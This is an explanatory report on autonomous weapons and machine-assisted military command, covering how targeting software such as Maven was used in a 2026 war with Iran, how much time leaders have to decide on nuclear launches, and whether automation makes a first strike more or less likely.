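# Autonomous weapons and the risk of an algorithmic first strike in military command and control

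## What are autonomous weapons, and where do machines enter military command?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have long used simple ones, such as mines. Weapons are used within a wider system of command and control, which comprises the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders learn of events, decide what to do and give orders. Software also does a growing part of this work, mostly as decision-support systems, which sort information, propose targets or recommend actions while a person formally decides.

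Automation of either sort can make a force faster. Some strategists fear that in a crisis between two armed states, this speed would leave commanders less time to think and make war more likely to start by mistake or because one side was afraid of being hit first. Others expect software to catch errors that tired officers make, and even to give commanders more time. The political scientist Horowitz (2026) lays out both positions in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and concedes that, at least for nuclear forces, nobody yet has the evidence to settle the matter.

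### A weapon defined by what it does

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, defines autonomous weapons by their function. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a person first switches the weapon on, and its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape or a radar signal. The weapon compares the reading with a "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, and attacks if they match. The person who switched it on therefore does not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where.

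Whether a weapon is autonomous doesn't depend on how it looks or how sophisticated it is. Mines qualify, as does a close-in weapon system, the rapid-firing gun on a warship that shoots down incoming missiles, when it runs in automatic mode. An autonomous weapon doesn't have to use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A drone whose pilot watches a video feed and chooses every target is not an autonomous weapon, however advanced the aircraft. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that someone has already picked.

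The word "select" is difficult to apply. The US Department of Defense, in a directive that the White House ordered it to update in 2026, calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* tests that phrase with a swarm of drones. Scouts spot a formation of enemy tanks from the air, a brigade launches the swarm twenty minutes later, and by the time it arrives the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive does not make clear whether a person has still selected the targets if the drones then search the area for individual tanks.

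A United Nations expert group that meets in Geneva ran into the same problem. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, its chair said that humans have selected the target when the attackers themselves identify a particular formation, but not when the system picks from within a class of objects. He also said that the group's working description, adopted in September 2026, depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers built it for. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari sees an odd consequence of the description covering any "combination" of weapons and components that operate together. A distant sensor or an analysis program might count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it could supply one with data. It is unclear whether the delegates intended this, but it is a fair description of how modern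 forces work, with the weapon at the end of a long chain of such components.

### One reported threat, in five steps

In a hypothetical case, a frigate is patrolling off a disputed coast during a tense week. Its radar shows an object 36 kilometres away, flying low over the water and closing at 300 metres a second, so it will reach the ship in two minutes. Five things have to happen before the frigate fires, and a machine can take part in each.

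| Step | A person | A decision-support system | An autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect: is something there? | An operator notices a mark on the screen | Software merges radar, satellite and radio data and raises an alert | The weapon's sensor registers an object |
| Classify: what is it? | The operator compares its speed, height and signals with known types | Software proposes "anti-ship missile, 87 per cent" | Software checks the reading against the target profile |
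| Judge intent: is this an attack? | The captain weighs the week's politics, the other side's habits and the chance of a navigation error | Software retrieves similar past tracks or estimates the odds of an attack | There is no such step; a match with the profile takes its place |
| Decide: what to do? | The captain fires, warns or waits | Software ranks the options and the captain picks one | Nobody decides now; a person did so on switching the weapon on |
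| Execute | A gunner aims and fires | Software assigns a gun and passes on the order | The weapon fires |

Intent is the difficult step to judge because no sensor measures it. An aircraft on a training run and one on an attack run can fly at the same speed and height and give the same radar return. The captain may well guess wrong, but she can draw on information that the radar does not register, such as a telephone call from the other navy or the fact that its pilots have buzzed the ship every morning since Monday. With an autonomous weapon, somebody made that judgement in advance, perhaps hours earlier, by deciding that anything matching the target profile in this stretch of sea is hostile. The ICRC concludes from this that a commander who activates such a weapon has to assess beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it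 is active. By the same reasoning, she would have to foresee every political situation in which one of those strikes might occur, which is much harder.

With decision support, the captain still makes the decision, but she has two minutes to make it, with a label and a percentage in front of her. Experiments can measure how often people in that position look for contrary evidence and how often they simply accept the output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

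### Human in, on and out of the loop

Writers use stock phrases for the person's role in the last two steps. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) gives the example of certain "fire and forget" guided missiles, which find their own way to a target that an operator has identified.

With a human *on* the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. One example is a close-in gun in automatic mode, watched by a sailor who can break off the engagement. An older version of the US Department of Defense directive allowed such supervised weapons for the local defence of ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, but not for selecting people as targets.

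When a human is *out of* the loop, nobody approves the attack or can stop it. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy of the early 1990s, a drone that searches for enemy radars and destroys them. According to Just Security, it is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition.

A weapon can be autonomous even if a human supervises it. The Pentagon's definition, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. According to the ICRC, operators watch almost all autonomous weapons in service in real time and can intervene, and armies typically use these weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships.

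"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe how a machine is used as much as the machine itself. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. A new order or a changed setting could switch the same drone from one arrangement to the other, and an enemy watching it fly past could not tell which applied.

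American policy does not require a human in the loop for every weapon, although many people believe it does, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) confirms that the policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has made a commitment on nuclear weapons, declaring in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

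### Nuclear command, and the systems that serve it

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, distinguishes nuclear command from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), two terms that people often confuse. In American doctrine, nuclear command is the president's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear operations. Its five functions are managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces once the decision has been made. NC3 consists of the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and staff that people rely on to carry out those functions, including those that bring warning to leaders and take launch orders to nuclear forces. For example, a president who chooses to wait after a missile warning is exercising nuclear command, while the satellite that detected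 the heat of the rocket engine and the line on which an officer told the president about it are part of NC3.

A government can keep the decision to use nuclear weapons entirely human and still automate much of the detection and classification that informs it. President Biden and President Xi agreed in November 2024 that people must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, which covers the "decide" and "execute" steps. Detection and classification happen at lower levels, and much of that work takes place outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. By Shanahan's account, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more ordinary sensors, intelligence programs and networks feed into them or could. He worries that a leader might unknowingly act on information that AI in those neighbouring systems has helped to shape.

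### Striking first, and the reasons to wait

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's forces or command before it can use them. One motive is pre-emption, when a state attacks because it believes the other side is about to. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after a first strike. It depends mainly on weapons that an attacker cannot find, such as submarines at sea and truck-mounted missile launchers that move around.

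In another invented example, two rivals each keep 100 missiles in silos at known locations, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 95 of the other's. A state that strikes first then faces only five missiles, while one that waits risks being left with only five. Even if both prefer peace, each has a reason to hurry as soon as it suspects the other of hurrying. If each moves 60 of its missiles to submarines that the other cannot locate, even the best surprise attack leaves 60 for the reply, so neither state gains much by going first or loses much by waiting.

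The second situation has first-strike stability, meaning neither side gains enough from striking first to be tempted, even in a crisis. War can still happen, but in Horowitz's account it should come only if a government deliberately chooses it because its core interests are at stake, not because it was afraid to wait.

A state that doubts its missiles would survive an attack can also adopt launch on warning, which means launching them when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. This saves the missiles from destruction, but the decision to launch then depends on the warning being correct, and leaders may have only minutes to check it. Shanahan notes that they could have days or weeks in other nuclear scenarios.

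### Accident, misreading and choice

Conflicts can escalate, meaning widen or intensify, in different ways, and automation affects each differently. The earlier example of the frigate can illustrate this too.

*Accidental escalation* results from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. For example, after a drill, the crew leave the ship's gun in automatic mode. The gun shoots down a patrol aircraft whose radar return resembles a missile's, and the other navy fires back.

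*Inadvertent escalation* occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as escalatory. The frigate's government sends drones to destroy a coastal radar that guides anti-ship missiles, which its ministers consider a limited step. The radar also warns the other state of nuclear attack, and that state's leaders interpret its destruction as the start of a nuclear first strike.

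*Deliberate escalation* means intentionally widening or intensifying a conflict. For example, a government that is losing at sea might bomb the enemy's main port, knowing that this will widen the war but hoping to frighten the other side into a settlement.

Pre-emption is hard to place among these categories because a deliberate strike can result from an accident. A leader who strikes first to forestall an attack does so on purpose, but may believe the attack is coming only because of a faulty sensor or a wrong label on a screen.

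### Two debates that seldom meet

Humanitarian organisations and lawyers have led the public argument over autonomous weapons, mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The precedents are landmines and blinding lasers, so the debate has focused on whether a machine can tell a civilian from a soldier, and who is responsible when it cannot. The ICRC's executive summary mentions the danger of escalation in a single phrase. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists "security concerns" after legal, ethical and accountability concerns, but it also reports that the text agreed that September was narrowed from international law as a whole to humanitarian law only. Anews reports that the talks will continue under a mandate for 2027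 and 2028.

The argument over nuclear command is older and has different origins. Horowitz traces it to Albert Wohlstetter and Thomas Schelling, strategists who asked in the late 1950s whether two hostile states could each risk waiting rather than striking first. It concerns the balance between governments and has little to do with how a single weapon behaves on a battlefield.

Neither the ICRC's paper nor the agreement between Biden and Xi covers a case in which a program in a conventional headquarters mislabels a radar track and officers pass the error up to a nuclear commander. The paper sets aside decision-support systems, which the ICRC treats as a separate concern, and the agreement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons.

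Autonomous drones that hunt missile trucks in an empty desert would raise few objections under humanitarian law, because the trucks are military objectives and no civilians are near. Yet Shanahan thinks that the ability to find such launchers reliably could make a state doubt its second strike and push it towards using its missiles early. Horowitz describes the same worry but doubts that it will come true soon, since an attacker would have to track launchers all over a large country at once and hit them before they moved. Their disagreement is about sensors, distances and timing, and a lawyer checking each strike for harm to civilians would have no reason to consider it.

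## Which command decisions are already automated or machine-assisted?

As of late 2026, software does much of the detecting and classifying in the best-equipped armed forces, while people still formally approve most attacks on ground targets. The main exception is missile defence, where some weapons fire unless a person stops them. Nuclear forces automated part of their early warning decades ago, but the United States, Britain, France and China have declared that people will still decide whether to launch.

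Commanders and contractors report hitting large numbers of targets but give few details about how they chose them. Almost everything about nuclear command is secret.

### Missile and air defence

Patriot missile batteries on land and the Aegis system at sea have automatic modes, as do the close-in guns on warships. Patriot and Aegis crews have shot down aircraft that posed no threat.

Such defences were used heavily in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. That May, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Congress that American and partner forces had intercepted more than 6,000 one-way attack drones (drones that destroy themselves on impact) and 1,500 ballistic missiles (Cooper, 2026, *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper before the House Committee on Armed Services*). That is roughly 200 interceptions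 a day over 38 days of major combat.

It is unclear how many of those shots a person approved individually, because a crew can authorise each launch or leave the battery in automatic mode, and interceptions are counted the same way in both cases. Cooper mentions that American soldiers served inside allied Patriot units, partly to coordinate the rules for who fires at what, which is a kind of control people exercise before the missiles arrive.

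### Drones that steer themselves

In Ukraine, each side jams the radio link between the other's pilots and their drones. The link is most likely to fail near the end of the flight, when the drone drops low and the pilot needs the link most. Developers have responded with software that tracks a target the pilot has marked and steers the drone into it after the link is lost. Because a person picked the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, but one that searches for any vehicle of a given type could carry the same camera and much the same software.

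No reliable public count separates drones that a pilot steers all the way from drones that home in by themselves. The head of US Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, attributes over 70 per cent of more than a million Russian casualties to drones, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. That figure does not separate them either, so it cannot be used to estimate how many of those casualties involved autonomous homing.

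Reports from Iran also leave unclear whether people or machines chose the targets. The strategist Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, describes Iranian crews bringing missiles and drones out of hiding to fire them while American drones circled overhead, waiting to find and destroy them. He doesn't specify whether the American drones or their operators picked the launchers. According to Cooper, US forces also used a mid-sized class of one-way attack drone in combat for the first time. Such a drone can fly to fixed coordinates, so the lack of a pilot does not mean that it chose its target.

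### The Maven Smart System

Much more is public about decision support, especially the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US armed forces. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first to search drone video that analysts had no time to watch. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has pieced together how the system works from official demonstrations, company documents and interviews. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Central Command's version drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024 and has added more since.

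Computer-vision models scan live video from drones and satellites, draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a target and make a first attempt at classifying it. An analyst is then responsible for checking the label. Next, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons for the strike and compares them by distance, fuel and the time they would need. An officer picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said this work used to take eight or nine separate systems. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the software can also review damage reports after an attack and draw up a new target list within minutes.

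None of these steps is much like judging intent. In a bombing campaign the attacker already regards the other side as hostile, so the analyst judges whether a building is a military target, not whether an attack is coming. Language models could extend the system to judging intent. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can help analysts interpret what an adversary means to do. CSIS gives no example of an officer relying on a language model for this in wartime.

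### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. On 11 March, Cooper put the total at more than 5,500, according to DefenseScoop. After three weeks, the pace was 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026), citing CSIS. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), Stanley puts the final total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, and says the force used Maven "across the entire battle space".

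Maven did not necessarily find all 13,000. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of how Maven was used in the war. It did release activity figures, which show that classified use rose 89 per cent from one month to the next and that the system processed about 20 billion tokens on one of its busiest days. Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model takes in and produces, and people can use a great many of them to summarise reports or write code, without choosing any target.

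CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 lend this some support, because about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. That is an impressive gain in staff efficiency, but an exercise cannot show how often a system picks the right building in a real war, where maps are out of date and the enemy hides things.

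A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, though officers may have had longer for each, because many people can work at once and much of the list existed beforehand. Maven and Claude, an Anthropic language model that the Pentagon has since moved to replace after a contract dispute, proposed hundreds of targets while planners were preparing for a possible war. They also supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) attributes this account to unnamed sources who spoke to the Washington Post.

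Once the war was under way, the time available to check each target depended on the number of reviewers. If 400 new targets a day reach a headquarters where 20 people each spend twelve hours reviewing them, each target can get 36 minutes of one person's time. With five reviewers, it gets nine minutes. The actual number of reviewers in the Iran campaign is not public, nor is the share of proposals they rejected.

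### What people still did

Officials have consistently said that people make the targeting decisions. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Cooper said in March, and New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) quotes him in April saying that people are "always in the loop". A Central Command spokesman told reporters that the tools do not make targeting decisions and that commanders take part in a rigorous legal process, according to a press report that Jewish World Review reposted. If these statements are accurate, a person approved every target, but it is unclear from them how much that person knew about the target.

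On the first day of the Iran war, a US cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from 156, including 120 children, to at least 175. According to Klare's account of a preliminary military assessment, the building had once been part of a base, and intelligence maps did not show that it had long since become a school. It went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, by the same account. Other officials blamed people and told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

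Both accounts could be true. Someone may have failed to update a map, and software may then have carried the old entry onto a target list. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. An officer who approves a strike using the same outdated map adds little protection. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* a Ukrainian drone developer's view that Minab exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

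Stanley expects people and machines to catch each other's mistakes and so save lives in the long run. But *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which examined Maven's first use in Somalia, found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Faster software has more clearly helped American aircrews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credits AI with cutting the time it takes threat intelligence to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds.

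Other countries use comparable tools. Israel has for years used systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) report in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that an Indian officer claimed 94 per cent accuracy for an AI targeting system India used against Pakistan in May 2025. They calculate that about one strike in seventeen could then be wrong. This assumes the officer was counting strikes. He may have been counting something else, such as correctly labelled images, and a mislabelled image need not lead to a strike.

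### Nuclear warning and planning

Nuclear early warning was partly automatic long before the recent growth of AI. Computers process satellite and radar readings and raise alarms. In 1983 a Soviet system reported five American missiles with its highest level of confidence, and an officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false.

It is much harder to establish how far newer AI has entered these systems. The analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, behind planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They added that progress on nuclear uses has not stopped, for example in the cybersecurity of NC3 systems.

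Serving officials have said little that would test this assessment. According to Salem's *STRATCOM*, Correll told a symposium that the Pentagon is modernising NC3 and also integrating AI and autonomous systems. This doesn't necessarily mean that the AI is going into NC3. At another conference, he promised that AI would not replace humans for key decisions, but he expected it to flag signs of change long before an analyst could and to provide decision-support and wargaming tools at the strategic level. He also admitted that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in using new technology.

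In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the subject at the White House, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong. He thinks AI belongs throughout the system, especially in warning and detection, so long as a person makes the initial decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, imagines software that tracks which targets other weapons have already destroyed and recommends options to the president. He also imagines weapons that search for their own targets once the president has approved a general plan, though he says no American nuclear delivery system can do this now. Both men are describing what AI could do for nuclear command, and their comments are not evidence that the Pentagon has installed it.

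The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, gave a more worried assessment in September. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, the group says AI is already entering nuclear work through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. This can be reconciled with Scharre and Depp, because AI can be a low priority for the Pentagon and still be entering nuclear work, and because the group counts the wider information that reaches nuclear commanders as well as the systems they own.

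### Launch decisions and the work around them

Singer doubts that any government will let AI decide on a nuclear launch. He argues that political leaders do not willingly give up the most important decision they could ever face, and that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined to. There is also no data from past nuclear wars to train a model on, and an enemy might feed it false inputs. He adds that armies buy AI for tasks where they are short of time or staff. Conventional war involves finding a moving target, hitting it, checking the damage and starting again, thousands of times. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago, so he thinks AI has little to add.

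This last argument is weaker than the others. Vaddi gives the example of a mobile missile launcher in a forest. American strategy includes threatening such weapons, and because information on the launcher's position may be out of date, a planner might assign two or three warheads to it to be sure of hitting it. Software that found the launcher quickly would be useful for a nuclear mission, or would let a conventional drone do the job instead. An army could therefore want Maven's methods for nuclear targets without wanting a machine to launch anything.

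*The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, an opinion article in The New Republic, discusses "left of launch", the American term for stopping a missile before it takes off, whether by cyberattack, sabotage or bombing. It reports that a company called Rhombus Power won a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for "strategic decision making", and has tracked North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. The article infers that predictions from such software could soon encourage pre-emptive strikes on nuclear forces.

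The contract description, as the article quotes it, does not mention nuclear weapons, and tracking another country's launches is very different from planning to prevent them. The article also reports that one Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and got 25,000 (78 per cent) right. That means little without knowing what the predictions were about and how often a simple guess would have been correct. Rhombus officials claim that their software has calmed a crisis by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not the nuclear preparation it could have been mistaken for. The article raises a reasonable suspicion about what the Air Force is buying, but the contract and the launch tracking do not show that AI is now part of nuclear command. They also do not contradict Singer, who is writing about who decides to launch.

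### China and Russia

China's armed forces want AI for much the same conventional work. Singer says they are building networks that combine data from many units, drone swarms that overwhelm defences, and decision aids for striking quickly at the systems an enemy uses to find and hit targets. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence, because a military would be unlikely to reveal its most secret project in a public tender. China's command structure is a better reason to expect restraint, since it reserves launch authority for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party.

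More specific claims about China should be treated with caution. Nazir and Imtiaz say that China uses AI to manage warships and evaluate threats, then say nearly the same about India, citing the same research paper for both.

Russia's best-known case of nuclear automation is Perimeter, a Soviet-era system for retaliating if an attack has killed the leadership. A newer one is Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. McGuire says Washington has long worried about Poseidon's effect on the strategic balance and arms control, and about accidental use and escalation.

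Poseidon poses an accident risk partly because most radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so a torpedo running deep would have trouble receiving new orders. At 100 kilometres an hour, a 7,000-kilometre crossing would take almost three days, and the two governments might well agree to a ceasefire in that time. If officers choose the target before launch, Poseidon is not an autonomous weapon, but they may be unable to call it back. Outsiders do not know whether Russia has built in a way to recall it or given it any freedom to choose among targets.

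### Functions, human roles and evidence

| Function | Example | Human role | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down missiles and drones | Close-in guns, Patriot, Aegis | Approves each shot or supervises, depending on the mode | Good for the existence of automatic modes; none on how often crews used them in 2026 |
| Homing on a marked target | Attack drones in Ukraine | Pilot picks the target | Technique well known; no reliable count |
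| Searching for a target and attacking it | Harpy; perhaps some newer drones | Operator chooses when and where to release it | Good for Harpy; unclear for Ukraine and Iran |
| Finding and ranking ground targets | Maven | Analysts check labels; commanders approve strikes | Official statements and press reports; time spent on each target unknown |
| Nuclear early warning | Missile-warning satellites and radars | Officers assess the alarm; leaders decide | Good for older automation; poor for newer AI |
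| Nuclear analysis and planning | Decision-support and wargaming tools | Staff and commanders weigh the output | General statements by officials and analysts |
| Predicting launches in order to prevent them | Rhombus Power's software | Unknown | Inference in an opinion article |
| Deciding to launch | US president; chairman of China's Central Military Commission | Makes the decision | Declared policy, which outsiders cannot verify |
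| Delivering a warhead without a crew | Poseidon | Presumably orders the launch; control afterwards unknown | American officials' concerns; control arrangements secret |

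## How long do commanders have to decide, and does automation give or take time?

An American president who learned of a Russian missile attack might have two to ten minutes to choose a response, depending on the estimate. Software could add perhaps three or four minutes. Leaders in India or Pakistan might have no time at all, even with software. But these limits apply only if leaders think they must act before the missiles land, and they can often wait.

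### The time budget

The time left for a decision is whatever remains of the missile's flight after the other steps:

decision time = flight time − (sensing + assessment + convening leaders + executing the order)

Sensing lasts until a satellite or radar registers the launch. During assessment, officers establish what the object is and where it is heading. Convening means getting leaders on a call and briefing them. Executing the order includes sending it, checking that it is genuine and launching the weapons before the attack destroys them.

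The figures below are invented. In the middle column, software cuts sensing and assessment to a minute each. The last column also assumes that the enemy missile arrives ten minutes sooner.

| Minutes | Without new software | With faster software | Faster software, faster missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Sensing | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Convening leaders | 6 | 6 | 6 |
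| Executing the order | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Left for the decision | 10 | 14 | 4 |

The software saves four minutes against either missile, and without it the leaders would have no time to decide against the faster one. Even with it, they have less time than they did before either side bought new technology. Simple subtraction slightly underestimates the time left, though, because staff can start telephoning ministers before the analysts have finished.

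### The American sequence

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes what would happen if Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States and the president wanted to respond before they landed. Bruce Blair had been a missile launch officer and spent decades studying nuclear command.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rocket | 1 |
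| 1–4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real | 3 |
| 4–10 | Officers reach the president and explain the threat and the options | 6 |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | 7 |
| 17–22 | The president gives the order, the Pentagon sends it and crews authenticate it | 5 |
| 22–27 | The land-based missiles leave their silos | 5 |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | |

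Other estimates of the president's share of the time differ. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts put it at less than ten minutes, while a scenario by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) leaves two or three minutes at best. Much of the difference probably comes from how long each allows for officers to judge whether the attack is real. No president has ever had to make this decision, so none of the figures comes from a real case.

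Software could save little time in Blair's sequence. The satellite takes a minute to detect the rocket and transmits the data instantly. Instant assessment would give the president three more minutes, and instant detection would add a fourth. People and machinery take up most of the remaining time. Blair notes that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the emergency call in time, both in exercises and in real events. The last steps have also changed little in decades. A 1975 study by the research organisation RAND, published by the National Security Archive, estimated that American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision.

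The extra minutes would also come early, when there is less evidence. In Blair's account, ground radars detect the missiles ten to fifteen minutes after launch and confirm what the satellites have reported. Faster software at the warning centre would not make the radars detect them sooner. A president told at minute seven instead of minute ten would have three more minutes to think, but only satellite data to rely on during that time.

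Software might help more by ruling out false tracks. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes a program that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. If such a program correctly ruled out a false track in the first few minutes, nobody would need to call the president. Agahi cautions that it might still be unable to determine the intent behind a real launch.

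### Shorter flights

A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in about 15 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service. NTI estimates about ten minutes in the extreme case, when the missile flies on a low, flattened path. In Blair's sequence, the steps other than the president's deliberation take 20 minutes. A 15-minute missile aimed at the silos would therefore land before the last American missile had left, even if the president decided instantly. Silos lie far inland, though, so a missile would take somewhat longer to reach them than to reach Washington. Blair also expected stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast to escape detection for their whole flight, which would leave software with no signal to process.

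India and Pakistan are closer still. NTI estimates that a Pakistani Shaheen missile would reach New Delhi in about seven minutes and an Indian Pralay would reach Islamabad in under six. *Early Warning in South Asia* (Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana, 2003) calculated that missile flights between the two countries could take as little as five minutes. It found that radars and infrared satellites would give about the same warning time, at best enough to confirm that the signal was genuine.

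Scientific American reports that a radar of the kind India imported from Israel could work out a missile's course within 110 seconds of launch. On a 300-second flight, that leaves 190 seconds to check the warning, find the prime minister, decide and carry out the order. American scientists once took eight minutes to establish that a warning of a Soviet launch was false. If Indian officers began an eight-minute check at 110 seconds, they would finish nearly five minutes after the missile landed.

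Mian and colleagues conclude that any response within the flight time would have to be predetermined and automatic, with a significant chance that a false alarm would start a nuclear war. Better software wouldn't help much, because 190 seconds is very little time even if assessment is instant. An article in ThePrint points out that South Asia is not unique in this respect, since Europeans also lived with nuclear missiles nearby during the Cold War.

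### Do leaders have to beat the missile?

In all these calculations, leaders are trying to launch before the enemy's warheads land. A US president can launch on warning, which American officials often call launch under attack, but does not have to. The Congressional Research Service notes that bombers could leave their bases early in a crisis and that missiles on submarines might survive an attack, so a president could wait. The flight time of the enemy's missiles would then no longer limit how long he had to decide.

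The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* states that the United States keeps the ability to launch during an attack but does not rely on it. The review describes U.S. forces as postured to withstand an initial attack, and expects time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios. The current administration may not share every position in this Biden-era document. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he did not plan another formal review and thought the policy of Trump's first term was very good, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*.

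Prompt launch also has a long history in American planning. A 1968 history by Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, suggested that firing on warning was the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American silos, according to documents held by the National Security Archive. The Carter and Reagan administrations later wrote the option into the war plans. Some analysts want to remove it so that a president would have to wait for better information before launching. Its defenders reply that having both prompt and delayed options strengthens deterrence, and that no president would be likely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack. Their second point is less reassuring during a war than in peacetime, because an all-out attack would seem more plausible.

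Faster detection makes prompt launch possible for China. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. The Pentagon thinks China is using these satellites and ground radars to build an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which is much the same as launch on warning. It also believes China has loaded missiles into more than 100 silos to support this capability.

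A government with no warning system must absorb an attack before it can retaliate. A good warning system would give China's leaders several minutes to decide whether to launch before the attack arrived, but they could also start a nuclear war by mistake in that time. The system would make them safer only if they remained willing to wait.

### Can faster machines give people more time?

The strategy scholar James Johnson argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025) that AI speeds up operations and so leaves officers less time to deliberate in a crisis. They also cannot easily see how a program reached its recommendation, which makes the recommendation hard to check under pressure. In *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, he acknowledges that the trend toward less decision time goes back to the Cold War.

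Johnson supports the claim largely with fictional scenarios. In one, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel, each side's software recommends countermeasures against the other, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. That is almost a hundred times as long as a missile takes to fly from Russia to the United States, but the people in the story receive too many recommendations, too quickly, to regain control, and nobody uses diplomacy. The scenario illustrates how AI might rush people, but because it is fiction, it isn't evidence of how likely this is.

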